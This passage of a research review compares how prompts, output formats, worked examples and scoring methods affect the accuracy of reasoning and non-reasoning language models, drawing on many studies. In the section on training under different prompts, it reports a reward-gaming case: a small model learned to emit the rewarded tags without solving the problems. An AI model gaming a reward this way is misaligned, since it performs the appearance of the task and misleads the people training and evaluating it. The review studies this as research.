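The idea of spare capacity has weaker support. Sonnet and Haiku solved almost the same share of problems step by step, so their step-by-step accuracy doesn't predict which of them JSON will hurt. Fan points out that on problems both solved, Sonnet needed far fewer tokens, a median of 94 compared with Haiku's 665. But when Fan later repeated one of the elaborate JSON tests, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the commercial service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed the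 same. Whatever the cause, the claim that Sonnet is immune to complex formats is uncertain.

Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 AIME problems. Requiring JSON lowered its accuracy by 5.3 points with extended thinking off and 2.3 points with it on. The loss was smaller with thinking on, as in Qwen3-8B, but the 3.0-point difference amounts to four problems, and neither loss was statistically significant.

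Output formats reduce accuracy most when they leave no room for reasoning. GPT-4o scored 58.7% in Fan's test when the JSON included a reasoning field and 17.0% when it had room only for the answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 10% when it had to submit its answer as a function call, a reply that consists of inputs for a program. These losses come from answering without reasoning first and have little to do with JSON.

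Ordinary style instructions might have a similar effect. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt containing a four-step reasoning method, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. With the same method inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

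Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state its conclusion first. In one reply, the model recommended walking before working out that the car had to be at the car wash. But in the condition with no successes, no reply ever mentioned this, so the order of the answer can't be the whole explanation. The long prompt also asked for short answers and put the model in the role of a job candidate. A model that reasons in a separate channel might avoid the problem by reaching its conclusion before starting its visible reply, but Jo didn't test this.

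### When scoring looks like lost ability

A format requirement also changes how often the marking program can find the answer. If the program counts every unreadable reply as wrong, then:

> measured accuracy = share of replies it can read × accuracy of those replies

Suppose a model solves 80% of problems when it answers freely and 75% when it has to follow a format. The grading program can read 85% of the free replies and 99% of the formatted ones. If readable replies are as accurate as the rest, the measured scores are 68% and 74%. The format appears to add 6 points, although it made the model 5 points worse. Removing a format rule can therefore lower a model's score without lowering its ability.

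Differences in readability can be even larger than in this example. Tam and colleagues scored the same kind of free-text GSM8K answers in two ways. A program accepted only answers that came after the exact words "The final answer is", while a language model looked for the answer anywhere in the reply.

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.5% | 86.0% | 3.5 |
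| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.4% | 85.8% | 18.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.9% | 55.7% | 8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.7% | 75.5% | 31.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.8% | 69.3% | 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4% | 52.4% | 42.0 |

Llama ranks ahead of GPT-3.5 and Gemini under strict marking but behind both under lenient marking. Adding marking rules is an alternative to using a language model to find the answers. Kurt re-marked one set of Llama's recorded answers to the letter task, which scored 35% with a strict rule and 57% when a language model read them. Adding a few rules for answers with hyphens, spaces or quotation marks raised the score to 61%.

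Marking errors can also exaggerate how much accuracy a format loses. Lee and colleagues first marked MATH-500 with a program and found an average loss of 10.1 points. The program missed some correct answers, such as "10%" where the answer key had "10", and it did so more often in formatted replies. When they used a language model to compare the answers instead, the loss shrank to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the marking. The program missed correct answers most often in Markdown, in 10.5% of replies, compared with 3.3% for free text.

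Researchers must also choose whether to count a correct answer in the wrong format. Lee and colleagues counted it because they wanted to measure reasoning. In their main comparison, constrained decoding raised the share of replies with a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2% but slightly reduced the number of correct answers. If they had required both a correct answer and a valid format, constrained decoding would probably have looked like a large improvement. That stricter measure may be the right one for software that can't use an invalid reply, but it combines reasoning with the ability to follow a format.

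Fan reports no extraction failures, but that doesn't rule out replies that were cut off before the model answered. When the marking program couldn't read the JSON, it took the last number in the reply. A reply that ran out of tokens halfway through a calculation would nearly always contain some number, so it would count as a wrong answer even though the model had never given one.

The program can read the wrong part of a reply even when the JSON is valid. For ReasonLab's Self-Analogical prompt, which JSON object the program read changed the score by more than 30 points. Preet and colleagues also gave a model up to three attempts to produce readable JSON before marking its answer wrong. Allowing only one attempt could lower the score for the same model and prompt.

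These problems don't cancel out when an evaluator compares two models. In Tam and colleagues' results, lenient marking added 3.5 points to Gemma's score and 43.5 to Gemini's. If a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model differed as much in how they phrase their answers, removing a format rule could change their scores by very different amounts without changing either model's ability to solve the problems.

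## Which prompt content do reasoning models still need?

Reasoning models still benefit from task information they can't work out for themselves, such as how severe a symptom must be to receive a given score. Worked examples help them less reliably and sometimes lower their accuracy. There is less evidence on these effects than on the effect of "think step by step", because few experiments have varied task information in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

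Suppose a prompt asks a model to rate a patient's sleep problems from 0 to 6. The instruction "Think step by step" guides how the model approaches the question. A definition of the symptom, a description of what counts as a 4, and an interview that an expert has already rated give it information about the scale. A procedure, such as checking an answer against each rule in turn, also adds information if it contains a method the model lacks. Otherwise, it only prompts the model to do what it already does.

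### Definitions and examples in psychiatric ratings

*LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested task information of this kind on 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. A trained rater had scored each interview for ten symptoms of depression, from 0 (absent) to 6 (severe), on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, a standard clinical tool. Twenty-five open-weight models then rated the transcripts. The study measured each model's mean error, the average distance between its scores and the rater's.

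The full prompt defined the symptom, described the severity levels, and gave example interview excerpts with ratings and reasons. Kebe and colleagues removed the definitions, the examples, or both for the standard and reasoning variants of Qwen 3 Next, an 80-billion-parameter model. They kept the required JSON format throughout.

| Prompt contained | Standard variant | Reasoning variant | Standard − reasoning |
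|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and examples | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| Definitions only | 0.94 | 0.90 | +0.04 |
| Examples only | about 0.98 | about 0.98 | about 0 |
| Neither | 1.15 | 0.97 | +0.18 |

The last column is the difference between the published errors, and two of its values differ from those Kebe and colleagues report. Rounding could explain their +0.03 for definitions only, but not their −0.03 for the full prompt. Their separate results for the ten symptoms average 0.878 and 0.893, a difference of about −0.015, so the −0.03 is probably a mistake. The two variants performed almost equally with the full prompt.

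The effect of the definitions and examples together is the error without them minus the error with them:

> standard variant: 1.15 − 0.88 = 0.27
>
> reasoning variant: 0.97 − 0.89 = 0.08
>
> difference in effects: 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.19

Removing this information therefore hurt the standard variant over three times as much as the reasoning variant. Reasoning reduced the error by 0.18 when the prompt had no definitions or examples, and not at all when it had both. Kebe and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly when the prompt gives little guidance, and that a good prompt can substitute for it.

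But reasoning replaced examples better than it replaced definitions. Examples barely changed the reasoning variant's error, with or without definitions in the prompt. Definitions lowered it by 0.07 without examples and by 0.09 with them, and the latter is about as much as they lowered the standard variant's error when the prompt had examples (0.10). This would make sense if a model can work out from an interview how badly someone sleeps, but has to know or be told which number the scale assigns to that.

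The definitions might matter more for a scale that was not in a model's training data, such as a marking guide that an evaluator has just written. The Montgomery–Åsberg scale dates from 1979, so a model may have learned some of it in training.

These results come from one pair of models on one task, and Kebe and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the comparison. Repeated runs with the full prompt varied by about 0.01, so the smallest differences in the table could be noise. All eight errors fall within the range they class as moderate (0.6 to 1.2).

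### Rating one symptom at a time

Reasoning models also benefited from having the task divided for them. Kebe and colleagues calculated each patient's total score, from 0 to 60, in two ways. The model either read the whole interview and gave a total, or rated each of the ten symptoms in a separate call, and a program added the ratings. The table gives the mean error in the total for five of the models.

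| Model | One overall judgment | Ten ratings, summed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B (non-reasoning) | 5.53 | 3.80 |
| Qwen 3 Next, standard variant | 8.88 | 4.30 |
| Qwen 3 Next, reasoning variant | 5.90 | 4.31 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (reasoning) | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 21.09 | 4.03 |

All 25 models had a lower error when they rated each symptom in a separate call than when they judged the whole interview at once. Reasoning models often went through the symptoms and added up scores in their reasoning before giving an overall judgment, but this was less accurate than ten separate calls. The two Qwen 3 Next variants fit the earlier pattern, since reasoning cut the error by about 3 points when the model judged the whole interview at once and made no difference when it rated one symptom at a time.

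Unreadable replies exaggerate some of these gaps, because each one counted as an error of 60 points. One Qwen 3 model had a mean error of 50.22 on the overall judgment, which is almost impossible to reach with readable answers. Kebe and colleagues say that reasoning models failed to give a readable total more often than a readable symptom rating. But the "total" column they cite matches the sum of the ten symptom counts for every model, so it doesn't seem to include failures on the overall judgment. Separate ratings also helped all nine non-reasoning models, for which Kebe and colleagues report no invalid replies, so the benefit doesn't depend on such failures.

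Prompt wording doesn't fully account for the improvement either. For each rating, the model received only the relevant part of the interview and a detailed definition of that symptom, while the prompt for the overall judgment included only an overview of all ten symptoms. Errors in separate ratings can also cancel out when a program adds the ratings up. The ten calls and the program together amount to a small agent scaffold.

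### A checking procedure and model size

*PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mostly describes an agent scaffold, but one of its experiments changed only the prompt, removing procedures and other task information one at a time. The task comes from the N-Queens puzzle, in which no two queens on a chessboard may share a row, column or diagonal. The model was given a board with one queen missing and had to name the missing queen's column.

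The full prompt contained the rules, an instruction to check each candidate column against every queen, worked examples for small boards, and a required answer format. The table shows how many points accuracy changed when Xu and colleagues removed each part.

| Part removed | 8B model | 30B model | 120B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking procedure | −24.9 | −15.7 | −8.1 |
| List of rules | −18.4 | −9.1 | −4.6 |
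| Worked examples | −11.7 | −4.6 | −2.3 |
| Answer format | −4.6 | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| All four | −59.5 | −49.1 | −38.6 |

Removing any one part of the prompt reduced accuracy less in the larger models, but those models also made fewer errors with the full prompt. Removing the checking procedure more than tripled the 120B model's error rate, from 3.6% to 11.7%, while the 8B model's rose about two and a half times, from 16.2% to 41.1%.

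The bottom row also shows that removing one part at a time can understate the parts' combined effect. In the 8B model, the four separate losses add up to almost exactly the loss from removing all four together. In the 120B model, they add up to only 15.7 points, while the loss from removing all four is 38.6. The larger model could apparently make up for any one missing part by using the others, but it could not do so when all four were missing.

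This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. The accuracies match those reported elsewhere in the paper for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-120B, so the three columns differ in developer and training as well as size. Average response times of about a third to half a second also suggest the models didn't reason at length, whatever their training.

The puzzle is also easier than it looks, because the queens already on the board occupy every column but one. The answer is always the empty column, and the diagonals don't matter. The 8B model scored 24.3% without guidance, so it probably misunderstood the board or the request. Under the minimal prompt, up to 35% of the smaller models' errors were replies that the marking program couldn't read. The results are better evidence of how much models need a clear statement of an unfamiliar task than of how well they search for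 solutions.

### Do worked examples hurt reasoning models?

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) raised the concern that few-shot prompts, which include worked examples, might impair reasoning models. Others turned this into general advice. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025), for instance, tells users to avoid few-shot prompts with R1 because they worsen its performance on complex tasks.

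*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* reports the opposite for mathematics. It tested five smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, but not R1 itself, along with two models from other developers. Examples or a step-by-step instruction improved accuracy in 72% of cases. Two of the DeepSeek models show why this result needs care:

| Test | R1-8B, no examples | R1-8B, five examples | R1-32B, no examples | R1-32B, five examples |
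|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.2% | 69.1% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| MATH | 64.3% | 66.7% | 42.3% | 79.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 62.5% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 57.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 43.3% |

Without examples, the 32B model did far worse than the 8B model on the three harder tests, which suggests that something was wrong with its baseline. The baseline prompt contained only the word "Question", the problem, and the word "Answer", which encourages an immediate answer. On MATH, many replies to this prompt had fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. On AIME, the 32B model instead averaged 414 reflections such as "Wait" per question, so it may have been stuck in loops. With five examples in the prompt, the average fell to 2.6.

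The examples therefore helped the 32B model partly by getting it to reason normally. The instruction "Let's think step by step" had much the same effect on MATH, raising the model's accuracy from 42.3% to 75.6%, 3.4 points below its score with five examples. This explains why the instruction had a large effect here but none in ReasonLab, where the reasoning models already reasoned under the baseline prompt.

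The 8B model's prompt used the labels "User" and "Assistant" instead, and its baseline was much better. Five examples lowered its accuracy on three of the four tests in the table. The losses on AMC and AIME were only five and four problems, but the loss on GSM8K was about 120.

The 32B model scored 56.7% on AIME with one example and 43.3% with five. The paper concludes that one example is best, but the difference is four problems out of 30.

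*From Harm to Help* (2025) supports DeepSeek's warning. It compared prompts with and without examples on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. The examples were relevant to each question and included long reasoning. Adding examples lowered accuracy, even when models trained on R1's reasoning received examples of that reasoning.

The problem also affects non-reasoning models. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added distracting material to eight correct examples and shuffled their premises, without changing the reasoning or the answers. On hard logic problems, accuracy dropped by 9.3% for the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-14B and by 4.9% for its larger version, Qwen2.5-72B. Stronger recent models scored within about 2% of what they had scored with clean examples.

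A longer prompt can add to the harm. In an experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy rose with the first examples in the prompt, but as more were added it eventually fell below that of a chain-of-thought prompt with no examples. The paper suggests that a model might do better with knowledge extracted from the examples than with the examples themselves.

Examples can still help a reasoning model when they contain information the question leaves out. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the full R1 model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30. Rated reviews can show where these reviewers drew the line between four stars and five, which the model can't work out by reasoning alone.

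Much of the conflict therefore comes from differences in the baseline and the task. Examples look helpful when the model wasn't reasoning properly without them, or when they show the boundaries between labels. They are more likely to hurt when the model already reasons well and the question contains all the information the model needs. LLaMADRS doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since its examples illustrated a rating scale but didn't help the reasoning variant, perhaps because there were too few to add to what the model knew. The comparison prompt also matters for non-reasoning models, as the reversed five-shot effect in Ariel and colleagues' experiment showed.

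### When added content does harm

The addition that most hurt ReasonLab's reasoning models was the background document that the Self-Generate prompt has the model write. It lowered their scores by 2.95 points, compared with 1.09 for the non-reasoning models, and they did worse than with the direct prompt in 29 of 40 model-dataset combinations. The evidence that it hurts reasoning models more is weak, because the published p-values imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 3.6 points for the 1.86-point difference in effects.

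Preet and colleagues point out that Self-Generate is the only one of their prompts that replaces the question's context instead of adding an instruction. By contrast, having reasoning models write their own worked examples lowered their scores by only 0.37 points, a difference that could easily be chance. These examples are separate from the real question, so a mistake in one may be easier to ignore.

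Rules that prevent one model's mistakes can cause mistakes in another. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared a simple step-by-step prompt with a restrictive one on GSM8K. The restrictive prompt called the model "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", required it to show its arithmetic, and banned common sense and outside knowledge.

| Model | Problems | Step by step | Restrictive prompt | Difference (points) |
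|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 91% | 93% | +2 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 93% | 97% | +4 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 96.36% | 94.00% | −2.36 |

One problem asks for the cost of party bags when the host needs 0.75 bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice and got $18. With the restrictive prompt, it multiplied 0.75 by the number of invited guests and got the right answer, $24. Khan argues that the restrictive prompt's rules made GPT-5 read problems too literally.

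The loss for GPT-5 is 31 problems, too many to be chance even if the two prompts never failed on the same problem. GPT-4o's gain of four problems is much less certain, since a split of four to none would happen by chance about one time in eight. The restrictive prompt also combines a role, a ban, a reasoning instruction and a format, so it is unclear which part caused the loss. It is also unclear which model "GPT-5" was, because the paper gives an identifier from October 2024, while the GPT-5 version in ReasonLab dates from August 2025.

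Results on programming are also mixed. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) found that light prompts about how to reason could still improve reasoning models' code. *Chain-of-Thought vs. Few-Shot* (2026) recommends using chain-of-thought prompts with GPT-5 only when better reasoning justifies the extra computation. That advice has limited weight because the model wrote its own test tasks.

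### Instructions that don't reach the reasoning

An instruction may also have no effect because the model doesn't follow it while reasoning. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models on 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each question came with one of six instructions about the form of the reasoning: use a given language, stay within a word limit, write in JSON, write in capital letters, avoid commas, or end with a set disclaimer. A program checked whether the models complied.

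On average, the six models followed the instruction in 15.6% of their reasoning traces. When the prompt asked them to write their reasoning in the visible reply and applied the same instruction to it, they followed it 57.3% of the time. None of them reasoned in JSON or capital letters when told to. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was told to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words. It exceeded the limit by discussing the limit itself, then answered correctly.

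The models did follow some instructions. DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language, and every model did so more than 27% of the time. Compliance was lower on datasets that were harder for the models, even after Kwon and colleagues accounted for reasoning length. Telling a model that its reasoning had broken the instruction and letting it try again helped, but compliance stayed below 45% for all six models. Training GPT-OSS-20B on suitable examples raised its compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%.

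An accuracy test alone can't show whether a model ignored an instruction or followed it without benefit. For example, one ReasonLab prompt asked models to reason inductively, and another asked them to reason like a reliability engineer. Neither made a measurable difference in the reasoning models. Preet and colleagues analyzed token counts and final answers but not the content of the reasoning, so the models may not have reasoned as asked.

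The instructions in ReasonIF concern only the form of the reasoning, and models may more often follow instructions about its content, such as to check every option. They do use some of what the prompt contains, since definitions improved the reasoning variant's ratings in LLaMADRS. An evaluator can check whether an open-weight model followed an instruction about content by reading its reasoning. Kwon and colleagues had to leave out the Claude models and OpenAI's o-series because those services didn't return the full reasoning.

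## Why would a reasoning model need less prompting?

The most likely reason is that reasoning models learn during training to do what a prompt would otherwise have to elicit. "Let's think step by step" gets a model to write intermediate steps instead of answering at once, and reinforcement learning rewards such steps until the model writes them without the instruction. Several experiments support parts of this explanation, but no one seems to have run the most direct test, which is to remove the instruction at different points in training. Some of the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models could also have other causes.

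### How training could replace the instruction

A language model writes one token at a time, so the first few tokens strongly affect whether a reply contains any working. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B answered grade-school mathematics problems directly, its most probable first tokens were a dollar sign and numbers such as "16". When they changed the model's internal activity to trigger reasoning, the most probable first token became "Let", a common start to a worked solution. If a chain-of-thought instruction causes a similar shift, that would explain why ReasonLab's five triggers gave such similar gains.

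Reinforcement learning can make the same shift permanent. In DeepSeek's method, the model attempts each question 16 times, and each attempt earns a reward. The training program then compares each attempt with the others:

> advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16 attempts) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose four of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. Each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If attempts with written working succeed more often, working also becomes more probable, including the "Let" that begins it, until adding the instruction makes little difference.

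### The template that stayed in place

Every training prompt for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the usual example of this process, included an instruction to reason. Each question came in a fixed template that describes an assistant that "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers, with separate tags around the two parts. The template therefore combines a chain-of-thought instruction with an output-format requirement.

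The training figures in *DeepSeek-R1* imply that the model made about 5.3 million attempts (10,400 steps of 512), all with this template. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that training greatly improved the model's reasoning when it was told to reason, but not that the instruction became unnecessary. The final DeepSeek-R1 also went through other training, including a later stage that Marjanović and colleagues describe. That stage restarted from the base model, the version before any such training, and used about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 other examples. Those examples may be why R1 reasons in response to ordinary prompts.

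The template may have mattered most at the start of training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 mathematics questions. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that became R1-Zero, was the most likely to continue the text instead of answering the question. The R1 template made it answer more often. This matters for reinforcement learning because if all 16 attempts at a question fail in the same way, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

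R1-Zero's replies also grew longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training formula may be another cause. It divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Longer replies alone are therefore weak evidence that training rewarded useful steps.

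### Training one model under different prompts

In the EMNLP paper *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model absorbs the behavior requested in its training prompt. They trained five versions of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, prompting each to do something different before answering: reason, plan, write code, recall knowledge or list examples. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half for using the right tags. They trained a sixth version with no instruction and rewarded it only for accuracy.

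| Training prompt | MATH-500 | Average of five benchmarks | Mean reply length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.6% | 40.6% | 1,036 |
| No instruction | 70.4% | 45.4% | 1,570 |
| Reason | 73.2% | 47.0% | 1,039 |
| Plan | 69.6% | 45.6% | 962 |
| Write code | 66.2% | 46.6% | 919 |
| Recall knowledge | 71.0% | 44.0% | 1,078 |
| List examples | 71.2% | 47.6% | 774 |

The version trained without an instruction best supports the training explanation. It achieved three quarters of the average gain from the reasoning prompt. Its replies were 50% longer than the untrained model's, and a judge model found step-by-step reasoning in 69 more of the 811 replies. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase written reasoning even when no prompt requests it. The differences between the trained versions are less certain, since each version was trained only once and two of the benchmarks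 have fewer than 100 questions.

The prompts did produce different behavior. The version trained to write code did so in 409 more replies than before training, while each of the other versions did so in at least 159 fewer. But Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested each version with its training prompt, so the code version may have just been following its prompt. The untrained model wrote code in 511 more replies when it received the same prompt. The results don't show whether any of the behaviors would continue without the prompts.

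Other studies leave the same gap. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests several trained models with the prompts they were trained with, and *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) trains with a slightly modified version of R1-Zero's template. *RLPR* (2025) compares three training templates. Under one training method, all three led to replies of similar length, but another method lost 8.0 points with one of the templates. The training prompt may therefore matter more for some training methods than for others.

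Training can also reward a model for following the scaffold without reasoning. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B with the planning prompt, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 49.4% to zero. The model had learned to produce the right tags, which earned half the reward, without solving the problems.

### Learning when to reason

An instruction of a few words can replace training only if the model can already carry out the steps. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They had the base model write the answer. Where the reasoning model would have produced a different token, they shifted the base model's internal activations toward a particular kind of step, such as checking a result.

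For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, this method recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models on three mathematics benchmarks. With a push at about one token in nine, the largest base model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. Pushing in random directions reduced accuracy. For four models trained on another model's reasoning, the method recovered only 11% of the gap.

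Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while training on another model's reasoning also teaches new ones. An instruction could plausibly tell a model when to use steps it knows, but not teach it new ones. The reasoning model guided every push, however, so 76% is not what a prompt alone could recover. The lower figure could also reflect a failure to find the right directions.

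### An internal feature linked to reasoning

He and colleagues looked for the trigger using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared features under direct and chain-of-thought prompts and selected those that most changed the model's answers when activated. Then they gave the model the direct prompt and activated one to ten of these features, only at the first token of the reply. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

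| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, features activated | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 36.8% | 74.8% | 77.4% |

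Activating the features under the chain-of-thought prompt added at most 4.8 points in the first six models, and almost nothing in four of them. This resembles the pattern in ReasonLab, where a trigger adds little to a model that is already reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, activation rarely helped the first six models, but the chain-of-thought prompt rarely helped them either. Qwen3-4B's replies to that prompt averaged 510 tokens with very little variation, so a length limit probably cut most of them off.

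In Llama 3.1 8B, the feature also responded to requests to "think carefully", "solve the problem carefully" or explain the answer. It responded less to a prompt that asked the model to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Therefore" but without calculating anything. He et al. conclude that the feature tracks reasoning rather than its surface form. But all the prompts that activated it also required the reply to end with "Therefore, the answer is". The direct prompt didn't require this, and neither did the restatement prompt as quoted in the paper, so the feature may partly reflect this format requirement.

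The feature is also only weakly linked to the type of prompt. Across 200 GSM8K problems, the correlation was 0.14, so prompt type accounts for about 2% of the variation in the feature. Strongly activating the feature can start the reasoning, but the instruction may usually work in some other way.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, which tested candidate reasoning features in 22 setups. Between 45% and 90% of the features became active when the researchers inserted a few typical tokens into text without reasoning, and none passed all the tests. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports that features of single tokens detected under 5% of passages with backtracking once the telltale words were gone, while features of longer chunks detected 66%. These results are compatible with those of He and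 colleagues, because a feature could start the reasoning merely by making "Let" the first word.

### Other explanations for the difference

If reasoning models respond less to prompts because they have less room to improve, effects should shrink as baseline accuracy rises in any kind of model. ReasonLab's results suggest that this is not the whole explanation, since the reasoning models gained less than their remaining errors would predict. On four of ReasonLab's ten datasets, Preet and colleagues found no model that scored above 65%, yet the best prompt for the reasoning models led by less than 1.5 points on every dataset. In Ariel and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, models with more accurate forced answers gained more from reasoning, whereas limited room to improve would have made them gain less.

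If better general instruction training is the reason recent models need less prompting, they should need less even with reasoning off, and some do. The step-by-step instruction added only about a point to Qwen3 models' scores in non-thinking mode, and several recent commercial models lost no accuracy to format requirements. But instruction training can't explain why format requirements lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 only with thinking off, because both modes use the same weights.

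Familiarity with benchmark formats could also matter. If it does, scaffolding should help or hurt depending on how closely it resembles the training data. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with no reasoning training, on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% with only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with R1's. They suspect that its training data contained questions joined directly to their answers. Familiarity can therefore produce large prompt effects, but the format results for Qwen3-8B also count against this explanation, because a model has seen the same training data in both modes.

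The alternative explanation that is hardest to dismiss is that the reasoning and non-reasoning groups contain different models. If so, the difference in effects should be smaller when the same model is tested with thinking on and off, and this may be true for the step-by-step instruction. If the instruction has no effect on Qwen3 models with thinking on, as in ReasonLab, the difference for those models would be about 1 point instead of 4.6. The wording of the plain prompt explains part of why it is smaller.

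Results from He and colleagues allow a closer comparison of two models derived from Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K, the chain-of-thought prompt beat the direct one by 54.8 points in the ordinary model and 40.6 points in the version trained on R1's reasoning. The reasoning version's direct answers averaged 66 tokens, compared with 694 for its chain-of-thought answers. Evidently, a trigger can still help a reasoning-trained model when it would otherwise answer briefly. This fits the training explanation, in which the instruction becomes redundant only because the model already reasons without it.

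### An experiment to separate the explanations

The best test would use one hybrid model, with thinking on and off, and add or remove the step-by-step instruction, a role description and a format requirement in every combination. That makes 16 conditions. A pilot run would identify harder questions for the thinking mode, so that both modes start at, say, 60% accuracy. Each mode would also answer the other's questions, to check whether difficulty itself changes the effect. Some of the questions would be new, in an unfamiliar format. The explanations predict different effects of the instruction:

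| Explanation | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Near zero with thinking on; positive with it off, mainly where replies are otherwise short |
| Less room to improve | Smaller with thinking on, but equal once baseline accuracy matches |
| Better instruction training | Small in both modes |
| Familiar formats | Similar in both modes, but different on new questions |
| Different models in the two groups | Similar in both modes, even before matching |

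More than one explanation could be partly right, so the sizes of the effects would matter as well as their direction. The experiment also couldn't show how the model came to reason without an instruction. To find out, researchers could save copies of a model at several points in its reinforcement learning and test each with and without the training template. If the training explanation is right, the template should have a large effect on the early copies and almost none on the late ones.

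## How should evaluations prompt the two kinds of model so that their scores can be compared?

No single prompt is fair to both kinds of model, so the choice of prompts should depend on the purpose of the comparison. To measure what models can do, evaluators should put equal effort into finding a good prompt for each model, then score the models on questions that weren't used in the search. To measure how well models will perform for users, evaluators should use the prompts that users write. In both cases, wording often matters less than whether reasoning is on, how many tokens a model may use and, for agents, which agent scaffold runs the model.

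The group averages that Preet and colleagues published for ReasonLab show how the prompt changes a comparison:

| Prompt | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models | Lead of reasoning models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt for both | 48.27% | 70.84% | 22.6 |
| Chain-of-thought for both | 52.68% | 70.69% | 18.0 |
| Best prompt for each group | 52.96% | 70.84% | 17.9 |

Giving both groups the same prompt can still favor one of them. The reasoning models' lead over the non-reasoning models is 4.6 points larger with a shared direct prompt than with a shared chain-of-thought prompt. This equals the difference between the chain-of-thought prompt's effects on the two groups, because any gain that only the non-reasoning models get from an instruction reduces the lead. Across all eight of ReasonLab's prompts, the lead ranges from 17.4 points with Plan-and-Solve to 23.3 with the repeated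 direct prompt. The non-reasoning group scored highest with Self-Analogical, and the reasoning group scored highest with the direct prompt.

A lead of about 20 points remains under any of these choices, but a small one might not. With the direct prompt, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on scored 0.2 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick, a non-reasoning model. If a chain-of-thought instruction helped Maverick as much as it helped the average non-reasoning model and did not change Qwen's score, Maverick would lead by about four points.

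### Choosing a prompt for a purpose

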